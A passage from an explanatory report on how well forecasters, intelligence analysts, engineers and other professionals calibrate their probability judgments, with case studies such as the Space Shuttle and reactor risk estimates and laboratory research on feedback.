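The volunteers received their Brier scores throughout and could see how they ranked on a leaderboard. They earned a flat $150 to $250 a year, plus a bonus for returning, regardless of accuracy. Moore and colleagues found that people with three years' experience were no better calibrated than newcomers, which suggests that the scores didn't teach calibration. Even people who worked alone and without training were overconfident by only 4 points, compared with about 9 in earlier research.

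One explanation is that people forecast more carefully when they know someone will score them. Another is that the website made people give a probability to every possible outcome and made the probabilities add up to 100%. The volunteers were also unusually well educated and willing to spend hours a week on the task. The experiment gives good evidence for the effects of training and teams, but much weaker evidence about why everyone's calibration was good to begin with.

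The tournament also produced the first superforecasters. After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, five from each of its twelve experimental groups, into five elite teams. Their scores held up in the second year, whereas they would have slipped back if luck had put them at the top. In the first week of a question, their average Brier score was about 0.13 on the modern scale, against 0.19 to 0.23 for the other groups. They had better calibration and discrimination than trained volunteers in ordinary teams. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Since all of them joined elite teams, the results don't show how much of their accuracy came from talent and how much from working together. These results are for questions about world events that resolved within about a year, and a later section looks at how superforecasters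 have done on AI.

Even good methods can do badly on a single question. In September 2011, one tournament question was whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone. If the officer had survived, the question might well have seemed easy in hindsight.

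### What training does for analysts

Forecasters in the tournament could look things up and revise their answers for months. Friedman tested what security professionals believe before they do either. Nearly 1,900 officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries, all students at four defence colleges, judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. On some questions, half the officials judged a claim and the other half judged its opposite. The two averages should have added up to 100% but typically came to 110%. The tournament's website prevented this error.

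Before answering, a randomly chosen group of the officials spent two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have scored better with less extreme estimates. This group's average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Both averages were still worse than 0.25. Friedman's participants were mostly not analysts and mostly judged facts, so their results can't be compared directly with the Canadian unit's. But they suggest that the unit's good record owed a lot to research and review, and not just to the kind of people who work in security.

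In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The analysts answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was bigger and rated their confidence in each answer. They also gave 90% ranges for the populations of cities, which should miss the true figure 10% of the time. Over the two rounds of testing, the ranges missed about 44% of the time, which is severe overconfidence. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident by about 12 points.

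After the course, the analysts' ranges were much better calibrated, but their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions had grown. The analysts who improved most on one task were not the ones who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people generally less confident without making them better at knowing when they were right. This is not surprising, because the materials emphasized overconfidence and told people to start with extremely wide ranges. The study had no untrained control group, and most of the analysts took the second test within days of finishing, so the size and duration of the effect are uncertain.

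The course would have looked successful to an agency that tested its analysts only on ranges, and harmful to one that tested them only on true-or-false questions. An agency therefore needs to know whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it trains them. A course like this would probably have worsened calibration in the unit that Barnes ran, whose forecasts were already underconfident.

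## Engineers: failure heights, accident rates and project estimates

Engineers are more used to numbers than intelligence analysts are. They estimate how much load a bank of earth will bear, how often a valve will stick and how many hours a job will take. They can check some of these estimates quickly, with a load test or when the job is finished. Other estimates, such as the chance that a reactor will melt down in a given year, can take decades to check.

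### Seven experts and a test embankment

In a 1974 test that accompanied an international workshop, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) piled extra fill onto an embankment north of Boston until it collapsed. Seven noted geotechnical (soil and rock) engineers predicted how much added fill would cause the collapse. Each gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and Christian (2007), in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*, uses them to show how experts misjudge their own uncertainty.

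The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of fill. The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, about 17% too low. Christian counts that as good, because failure depends on the total height and the new fill was only part of it. But none of the seven 50% ranges contained the answer, when three or four should have. Only three of the experts' ranges from minimum to maximum contained it, and several of these were about as narrow as the same expert's 50% range, or narrower. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that "minimum" and "maximum" mean very little unless people tie them to a probability.

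If seven well-calibrated people judged independently, all seven of their 50% ranges would miss with a probability of 1 in 128. But these seven engineers all judged the same embankment, so, like bridge players at the same table, they provide much less evidence than seven independent forecasts would.

The audience is a better comparison because it judged the same embankment. Twenty-six audience members sent in estimates after much less work, and 16 of their 50% ranges (62%) contained the answer. If all 33 people had judged independently, a gap that large between the two groups would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Christian says it isn't clear why the experts did worse. They may have trusted their methods of analysis too much to allow for the methods being wrong.

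Christian compares the ground under a site to a shuffled pack of cards, whose order is fixed but hidden. A bridge player sees all the cards a few minutes later and then plays another deal, but a geotechnical engineer rarely finds out how much more load an embankment could have carried, because engineers leave a margin of safety and most embankments stand. Many engineers compensate by measuring the ground as they build and changing the design if it moves more than they expected.

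A site investigation that finds no problem is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In Christian's example, an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a site contains a layer of soil that would liquefy in an earthquake. A boring finds such a layer 30% of the time if it exists, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. One boring that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 42%, and three lower it to 29%.

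### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing the seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

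The management figure varies between sources. Bryan O'Connor, a later director of Shuttle operations, put NASA's estimate before the accident at 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The engineers did not agree among themselves either. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

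| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so that is one surprise per 500 engine-missions, and he saw no basis for putting the chance of mission failure below 1 in 500.

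Solid-fuel rockets had a longer record. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected this reference class because those rockets had carried no crew. With people aboard, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

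Safe flights also encouraged officials to accept warning signs. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in a booster joint to a depth of one-third of their radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant that nobody understood the joint.

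The 24 safe flights could not settle the argument. A run of 24 would be almost certain if the risk per flight were 1 in 100,000, but it would also happen 79% of the time at 1 in 100 and 8% of the time at 1 in 10.

NASA lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights before the fleet retired in 2011. If the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses was 39%. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million, which is strong evidence against that figure. O'Connor's 1 in 10,000 fits only a little better, with a chance of about one in 11,000.

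The engineers' figure fits the whole record well, but the early flights were much more dangerous than that. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of flight experience and NASA's latest risk model to recalculate the risk at earlier points in the programme. According to collectSPACE, a space history website, the recalculated risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. At those rates, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights is 2.6, and NASA lost one. The chance of losing one or none would be about a quarter, so the recalculated risks are plausible but may be somewhat high. If they are roughly right, the working engineers were also overconfident, by a factor of about ten. Hindsight may even have raised their estimate, since Feynman interviewed them after the accident.

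Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after the two accidents had exposed those causes, and by the end of the program it was almost ten times lower. NASA's official estimates moved differently, according to The New York Times (2005). NASA put the risk at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, lowered it in stages to 1 in 254 by 1998, and raised it to 1 in 123 early in the next decade. Columbia was lost in 2003, but one loss in the 88 flights after Challenger doesn't refute even the 1998 figure, which implies a 29% chance of at least one.

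### Reactor accidents

In the early 1970s, commercial reactors hadn't been running long enough for engineers to estimate the risk of a severe accident by counting past ones, so they tried to calculate it from the probabilities of individual failures. Their main tool was the event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches through what could happen next. Each branch has a probability that assumes everything earlier on the path has happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence, and adding the results for all the paths that end in disaster gives the total risk.

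Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor. Two emergency pumps are then supposed to start, and either one is enough to cool the core. Each fails to start 1 time in 100, so both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. If the containment building then leaks 1 time in 10, radioactive material escapes once in 100 million reactor-years.

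The figure for the pumps comes from a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The figure is right only if the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten comes from something that disables both, such as a flood in the pump room, both fail about 1 time in 900, and a meltdown is about eleven times as likely. Data on each pump separately would not show the difference.

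The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full calculation of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. The MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen led the team, which put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a government official had asked at the start whether they dared try it before they knew how. Critics attacked the finished study for incomplete data, flawed calculations and unsound comparisons with other risks.

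The NRC then commissioned a review from a group under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method, but the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It did think the error bounds on them were "greatly understated", in the words of the NRC's summary. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and added that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

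The electricity industry's side disputed parts of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average figure was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. But it also estimated that the error bounds were too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal paper that compared the study with the operating record, cited an industry report's milder conclusion that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". Everyone in the dispute accepted that the bounds might be too narrow, but they disagreed about how much.

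People can easily understate the uncertainty in a product of several probabilities. If engineers know each of five probabilities only to within a factor of three either way, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12 when the errors are independent. If all five errors are in the same direction, the product can be off by a factor of up to 243.

Six months after the review, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, and the study's figure implied about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown in that time. The worldwide total is now about 20,000 reactor-years, for which the same figure implies one severe accident. Three have occurred, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. That is one accident in about 7,000 reactor-years, or one melted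 reactor in about 4,000.

If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would be an 8% chance of three or more accidents, so luck could explain the difference. In addition, Rasmussen's team studied American light-water reactors, not the Soviet design at Chernobyl. The central estimate was probably a few times too low, while NASA's managers were wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Fukushima is the clearest example of what the calculation missed, because a tsunami disabled the cooling of several reactors at once. *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), on risk analysis in geotechnical engineering, notes that the 1975 analysis did not include hazards from outside the plant, such as earthquakes.

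### Software projects

Software developers find out much sooner whether they were right, because a task ends after hours or months and the timesheet shows the actual effort. Managers often ask developers for a range that they are 90% sure will contain the actual effort. Typically, these ranges contain it only 60 to 70% of the time, and projects overrun their estimates by about 30%.

Part of the trouble may be that software professionals tend to ignore the confidence level they are asked for, as Jørgensen found in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*. A developer asked for 90% confidence might estimate 800 to 1,200 hours, but might have given much the same range if asked for 75%.

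In an experiment with the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen, he tested the effect of feedback. Twelve software professionals gave 90% ranges for the effort that 30 completed maintenance tasks had taken. They could consult a small database of similar work, and they learned the actual effort after each answer. Their ranges contained the actual effort 64% of the time on the first ten tasks, 70% on the next ten and 81% on the last ten. They improved a lot but were still overconfident after twenty rounds of feedback, which came faster than it would on a real project. The sample was small, and if everyone did the tasks in the same order, the last ten may have been easier.

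Feedback helped less in a later set of studies, in which developers estimated a programming task, judged how uncertain the estimate was, did the task and then learned how accurate they had been. Most were overconfident at first and remained so. Improvement seemed to require an explicit method for judging uncertainty instead of intuition, and even that was not always enough.

Jørgensen and Sjøberg propose such a method in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution of Previous Estimation Accuracy* and demonstrate it on data from 145 software projects. The estimator assumes that the next estimate will be off in the same way as earlier ones, so nobody has to judge their own confidence. If a team has records of 19 comparable projects, and the actual effort ranged from 0.8 to 2.1 times the estimate, a new job estimated at 1,000 hours gets a range of 800 to 2,100.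 If the new job is similar in kind to the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 gaps that the 19 old ratios create. Only two of those gaps lie outside the range, so the range has a 90% chance of containing the actual effort.

Managers may dislike such a wide range. A developer who answers "800 to 2,100 hours" can look less competent than a colleague who says "950 to 1,100", even if only the first is well calibrated. Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, suggests judging calibrated estimates by how informative they are, which favours narrow ranges.

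### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test experts' calibration when nobody can check their answers soon. His "classical model" mixes the questions of interest with test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low. These values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if the expert is well calibrated.

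The analyst compares those shares with what happened. If s is the share of true values that fell in a zone and p is the share that should have, the measure of mismatch is

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

added up over the four zones, where N is the number of test questions. The expert's score for statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a mismatch at least this large by luck.

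Two invented experts each answer ten test questions. For the first, one true value falls above the high value and the other nine fall inside the range, five below the middle value and four above it. The mismatch is 1.5 and the accuracy score is 0.68. For the second, two true values fall below the low value, three fall above the high value, and the other five fall inside the range, three below the middle value and two above it. The mismatch is 10.6 and the accuracy score is 0.014. Cooke's method multiplies each accuracy score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't get a large weight by giving absurdly wide ranges. The method can also give no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff.

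*Expert Elicitation*, an article on the method, covers 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 and reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. According to an encyclopedia article on the website Knowledge (XXG), 227 of the 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In 25 of the 33 studies, though, at least one expert had an acceptable score. The experts came from many fields besides engineering, so the figures describe specialists in general.

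A score below 0.05 doesn't prove that an expert is poorly calibrated, because one well-calibrated expert in twenty would score that low by chance. But chance can't explain why 71% of the experts did, and it is an even less plausible explanation for scores below 0.0001.

Weighting experts by score also improves the combined answer. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) measured how far the panels' predictions were from the truth. Compared with averaging the experts' medians equally, weighting the medians by performance improved the predictions by 43%. Combining the experts' full distributions and taking the median of the result improved them by 58% with performance weights and 29% with equal weights, so some of the gain comes from using each expert's uncertainty and some from giving better performers more weight. In 26 of the 33 studies, performance weighting also beat equal weighting on test questions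 that analysts had left out when they set the weights.

These results come from test questions with known answers, because the questions of interest usually stay unanswered. The method assumes that people who judge known quantities well will also judge unknown ones well. This is most plausible when the two kinds of quantity are similar, and less plausible for judgments of AI risk, to which a later section applies the method.

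### Components and whole systems

Engineers' failure estimates are most trustworthy for parts they have tested many times. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies scored engineers' probabilities for single components. But if 10,000 pump starts have produced 100 failures, the failure rate is about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points, and anyone who uses that rate will be well calibrated for similar pumps in similar use. By contrast, 24 safe Shuttle flights were compatible with almost any risk of failure up to about 1 in 9 per flight.

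Feynman described two ways of building an engine that differ in this respect. The usual way is to test materials first, then parts such as bearings, then the whole engine, so that engineers find most faults while they are still cheap to fix. Engineers designed and assembled the Shuttle's main engine all at once. When its turbine blades cracked, they could not easily tell whether the cause was the metal, the heat or the vibration, and testing complete engines to find out was extremely expensive.

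Even with good data on each component, engineers have to judge how the parts connect. The Terzaghi lecture observes that fault trees worked well for mechanical and electrical systems, where engineers can list every part. They were less suited to a Japanese tank farm on loose bay fill, where the result also depended on soil and earthquakes. Software projects pose a similar difficulty, since much of the effort goes into problems that no one had listed at the time of the estimate.

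Familiarity matters more than size in estimating failure rates. An airliner has more parts than most systems, but airlines fly so many of them that people can count accidents per million flights. A new design has no such record. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed far more often in their early flights than engineers' risk models predicted, because the models describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed its early faults.

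Cross and Vesely instead estimate the risk of a new rocket from the early flights of earlier ones. NASA could have done something similar before Challenger with its range safety officer's count, which gives a failure rate of about 4% per booster. The Shuttle had two boosters, so the risk from them alone would have been about 1 in 12. This is much closer to the recalculated 1 in 10 than the working engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was, though partly by coincidence, because the recalculated figure also covers dangers unrelated to the boosters.

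## Which conditions separate the well calibrated from the poorly calibrated

The St. Louis forecasters judged the chance of rain well for one gauge and badly for the whole city. Doctors overestimated the chance of pneumonia, while those who predicted survival for dying cancer patients in England and Wales were close to right on average. Calibration varied within one profession and sometimes within one person, which suggests that it depends heavily on the task. Psychologists have several theories about which features of a task matter.

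### Theories of when people judge well

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that competence depends on the task as well as the person. He attributed researchers' opposite verdicts on experts to the fields they had chosen to study. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers on thinking had studied physicists and others whose subject matter is stable. On his reading of the evidence, livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters judged well, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts judged badly. Doctors, nurses and auditors were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Experts tended to judge well when their tasks were repeated, the problems were predictable and feedback was available.

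The psychologist Robin Hogarth emphasized feedback, which is accurate and reliable in what he calls a kind learning environment and missing or biased in a wicked one. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes his two examples, a meteorologist for the kind environment and an emergency-room doctor for the wicked one. A wicked environment can make people more confident in something false. Hogarth's best example is an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019), an engineer's blog post, quotes a later version of the idea by Hogarth and two co-authors, in which an environment is kind when the conditions people learn in match those in which they later make judgments.

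In their handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler write that experience teaches people only if feedback is immediate and accurate, and that feedback can be accurate only if the task is predictable. For the second point they cite Shanteau and a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had studied errors of intuition, whereas Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders.

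Most of this work is about accuracy, and calibration requires less than accuracy does. The Sydney oncologists were well calibrated about survival times even though they could not predict them closely. So people can be calibrated at an unpredictable task, provided the frequencies stay stable long enough for people to learn them.

Gideon Keren, who ran the Dutch bridge study, gave the account that deals most directly with calibration. He split probability judgment into two processes: building a picture of the case, such as how the missing cards probably lie, and turning that picture into a number. He also thought it mattered whether the items being judged were related. Bridge players judge many deals that differ only in detail, so they can learn what a 70% contract feels like. The questions in a general-knowledge quiz range from city populations to the birth of Shakespeare, and each needs a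 new picture.

Keren's distinction helps sort the errors in the professional records. Surgeons ranked their patients well by risk but overstated the risk of death, so their error was mostly in the numbers they assigned. The same is true of the Canadian intelligence analysts, since a single formula removed most of their miscalibration. But the St. Louis forecasters who gave a whole city a lower chance of rain than one gauge inside it had misunderstood the problem itself.

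### Seven conditions and five professions

The theories and the five professions suggest seven conditions that might produce good calibration. One is stating numerical probabilities as part of the job. A person who says "probably" can't find out that the word has meant 60% in practice. A number helps only if there are many similar cases to check it against. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* quotes Ukraine's minister of power, who said two months before Chernobyl that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years. One accident didn't prove this figure wrong, and a century of safe running would hardly have confirmed it, because a reactor with ten times the risk would also have a 90% chance of running that long without a meltdown.

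People also need to learn the outcomes promptly and clearly, and it helps if their own actions don't change those outcomes. Hogarth's typhoid doctor got prompt, clear results, but he had caused them. Rewards for accuracy, whether money or standing among colleagues, might matter too.

The last two conditions are a stable environment, which lets past frequencies serve as a guide, and a baseline or model, which supplies a starting number. Weather forecasters have both. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) found that forecasters of temperature and precipitation did better than an operational computer model and about as well as a linear regression. Differences between tasks were much larger than differences between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent guide to how accurate its forecasts would be.

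| Condition | Weather forecasters | Bridge players | Physicians | Intelligence analysts | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers part of the job | Yes | No | Rarely | In the Canadian unit, rarely elsewhere | Yes |
| Many similar cases | Yes | Yes | Yes, for common illnesses | Few | For parts, not for new systems |
| Prompt, clear outcomes | Within 36 hours | Within minutes | Often never | After months, some ambiguous | Quick for projects, decades for rare failures |
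| Judge doesn't alter outcomes | Yes | No | No | Mostly | No, they change designs |
| Rewards for accuracy | Verification scores | Match points, indirectly | Weak; a missed disease costs more | Sceptical readers, few scores | Mixed; narrow estimates look competent |
| Stable environment | Yes, except over long periods | Yes | Mostly | No | For parts, not for new systems |
| Baseline or model | Statistical guidance | Exact odds for some deals | Published rates, often unknown to doctors | Seldom formal | Test records for parts |
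| Calibration | Good on routine rain | Good among experts, overconfident among amateurs | From poor to good, by task | Good but timid in Canada, mixed elsewhere | Mostly overconfident |

Weather forecasters meet nearly every condition, which is why writers on calibration so often use them as the example of good calibration. But the table can't show which condition produces good calibration, because seven conditions that each hold or fail allow 128 combinations, and there are only five professions to compare.

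No one assigned people to professions at random. People who like numbers may choose meteorology, and bridge players with poor judgment may never become experts. In a 2025 report, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, compared forecasters with doctors who were right only about 20% of the time when they were 80% sure of pneumonia, and concluded that feedback, not talent, explains the difference. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the two groups differ on almost every row of the table. The same report describes superforecasters as unusually knowledgeable, open-minded and fond of hard thinking, so talent presumably has some effect.

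### How unequal penalties distort a stated probability

An honest and well-informed judge may still state a number that is far from the truth if some errors cost more than others. Under the Brier score, people do best by stating what they believe. Suppose instead that missing an event counts w times as much as a false alarm. Someone who believes the chance is p and states r should expect a penalty of

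wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

The first term is the penalty if the event happens, and the second is the penalty if it doesn't. Raising r shrinks the first and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance:

wp(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which gives r = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 1, the best report is p itself. With w = 10, a person who believes the chance is 5% does best to report 0.5 / 1.45, or about 34%. The penalty multiplies the odds by w, so here a belief of 1 to 19 becomes a report of 10 to 19.

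| True belief | Best report if a miss is ten times as bad | Best report if a false alarm is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 71% | 2% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 80% | 98% | 29% |

In real jobs, w stands for blame, lawsuits and embarrassment. A doctor who misses a cancer is in the first column of reports, and a manager with a launch schedule to keep may be in the second. The reports always keep the same order as the beliefs, so the judge discriminates equally well but is badly calibrated. A reader who knew w could recover the belief by dividing the reported odds by it, but readers seldom know it.

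This distortion multiplies the odds, which pushes every forecast in the same direction, so all the points on the calibration curve fall on one side of the diagonal. It rained after 5.5% of the Weather Channel's 20% forecasts, as we would expect from a forecaster with w of about 4. By contrast, the Canadian analysts' forecasts were too close to 50% from both sides, which no value of w produces. Kelly and Mandel suggest that analysts understate their certainty to avoid blame, which would fit a penalty for being confidently wrong in either direction.

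The formula also lets us test whether fear of missing a disease explains the American primary care practitioners' overestimates. If it does, dividing the odds they stated by the odds the expert panel worked out should give a sensible w for each disease. For pneumonia, w is between 6 and 12, which is believable. It is between 2 and 11 for poor blood supply to the heart, between 17 and 26 for breast cancer, and at least 25 for urinary infection. For fear to explain these figures, doctors would have to dread missing a urinary infection more than missing heart disease, which is implausible. Unequal penalties may well raise doctors' estimates, but on these figures they can't be the main cause of the overestimates.

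### What feedback teaches in the laboratory

Unlike comparisons of professions, experiments can isolate the effect of feedback. With outcome feedback, people learn whether each answer was right. Performance feedback summarizes a batch of their judgments, such as by reporting that only 60% of the answers they were 80% sure of were right. Environmental feedback is information about the subject itself, such as which symptoms go with which disease.

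Performance feedback has the best record of improving calibration. In a 1980 experiment that Stone and Opel describe, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, participants received their calibration curves and scores and discussed them with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, mostly after the first session. In a 1992 experiment on predicting football games, feedback on calibration improved calibration, chiefly by reducing overconfidence, but did not improve discrimination. Feedback on discrimination improved neither.

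A person in a laboratory study can make two hundred judgments in an afternoon. A doctor who saw one suspected case of pneumonia every working day would need most of a year to make as many, and someone would still have to find out what each patient had.

Outcome feedback alone is much less reliable. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, gave American students five facts about each prospective juror and asked whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide, and how sure they were. The students could look up the answer of a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They did worse than the equation and were highly overconfident. Neither outcome feedback nor a first version of calibration feedback fixed this. Only an enhanced version of calibration feedback, in a third experiment, reduced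 overconfidence, and the students who received it relied more on the equation and judged better.

Sieck and Arkes review several reasons why learning the answers may not help. One is that people abandon a good rule after it fails. A rule that is right 77% of the time fails almost one time in four, so a person who switches rules after every failure will often abandon the best one. Another reason is that people may judge from the few similar cases that come to mind. If each case has a 77% chance of pointing to a particular answer, three recalled cases will all agree 47% of the time, and the person may then feel certain. Storing more cases wouldn't help if the person still recalled only three.

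Experience sometimes improves calibration. In a 2001 experiment that Sieck and Arkes also describe, participants studied the symptoms and diseases of either 80 or 240 fictitious patients, then diagnosed new ones. Those who had studied 240 were right more often but no more confident, so they were better calibrated. In their survey of the research, Kelly and Mandel found some studies in which outcome feedback improved calibration and others in which it turned overconfidence into underconfidence.

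Like the students, professionals sometimes neglect a useful equation. Emergency doctors in one study had a simple and accurate formula for spotting heart disease, but once its use became optional, they applied it to only 2.8% of patients. Having a baseline doesn't ensure that people use it, and overconfidence can be what stops them.

### Cases that don't fit

Prompt outcomes are not enough to make people well calibrated, as the Warsaw bridge players show. The laboratory work helps explain their poor calibration, because bridge gives players only outcome feedback. A player who privately thinks "this should make" and then fails has no record that contracts of that kind succeed 60% of the time. The chess players are harder to explain, since they overrated themselves despite having official ratings. But a rating measures how well somebody plays. The players had received no performance feedback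 on their estimates of themselves, because no one had told them how far off those estimates were. Hope may also be part of the explanation, as Simons thought it was for his bridge club.

According to Kelly and Mandel, intelligence analysts get late and incomplete feedback on their performance, if any, and Shanteau had listed them among the professions that judge badly. Yet the forecasts from Barnes's Canadian unit were good. Similarly, tournament volunteers with three years of Brier scores were no better calibrated than newcomers. People seem able to reach decent calibration without a long period of scoring if they have time to look things up, a fixed numerical scale, and colleagues or scorers who will check the result. The unit's forecasts were also mostly short-range.

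The tournament volunteers were also well calibrated without being paid for it. Tying a prize to accuracy made no difference in Warsaw, but the prizes were small, so this is weak evidence about the effect of large rewards.

Meteorologists are about as well calibrated as other people on general knowledge questions, as Keren's account would predict. They have learned to turn pictures of the weather into probabilities, and a quiz doesn't provide such pictures. Auditors who are expert on a firm's accounts receivable may likewise be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A professional's calibration on one task is weak evidence of their calibration on a similar task, even when both draw on the same knowledge.

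Training transfers badly, perhaps for the same reason. After Kelly and Mandel's analysts took their commercial course, their improvement on ranges had almost no correlation (−0.06) with their improvement on true-or-false questions, although both tests were about city populations. The benefit of the tournament's hour of training did last all year, but the project tested it on the kind of forecasting it was designed for. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a review of 56 studies in which teaching people learning strategies improved calibration by a little over half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The improvement came largely from methods that made learners check their own understanding.

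### Is some of the overconfidence an artefact?

People tend to look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. Several psychologists have argued that much of this effect, and some of overconfidence in general, comes from how researchers choose questions and analyse the answers.

Random error is enough to produce the hard–easy effect, in which people look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. For example, a person might answer 100 easy questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each, and 100 hard ones, with a 60% chance. She knows which are which, but on one question in five of each kind she carelessly writes down the other number. Of the 100 answers she marks "90%", 80 are easy and 20 are hard, so about 72 + 12 = 84 are right, and she looks overconfident. If all 200 answers are sorted by difficulty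 instead, she looks underconfident on the easy questions, where she was right 90% of the time and her average stated confidence was 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. She looks overconfident on the hard ones, where her average stated confidence was 66% and she was right 60% of the time. Yet over all 200 questions, her average confidence and her share of right answers are both 75%.

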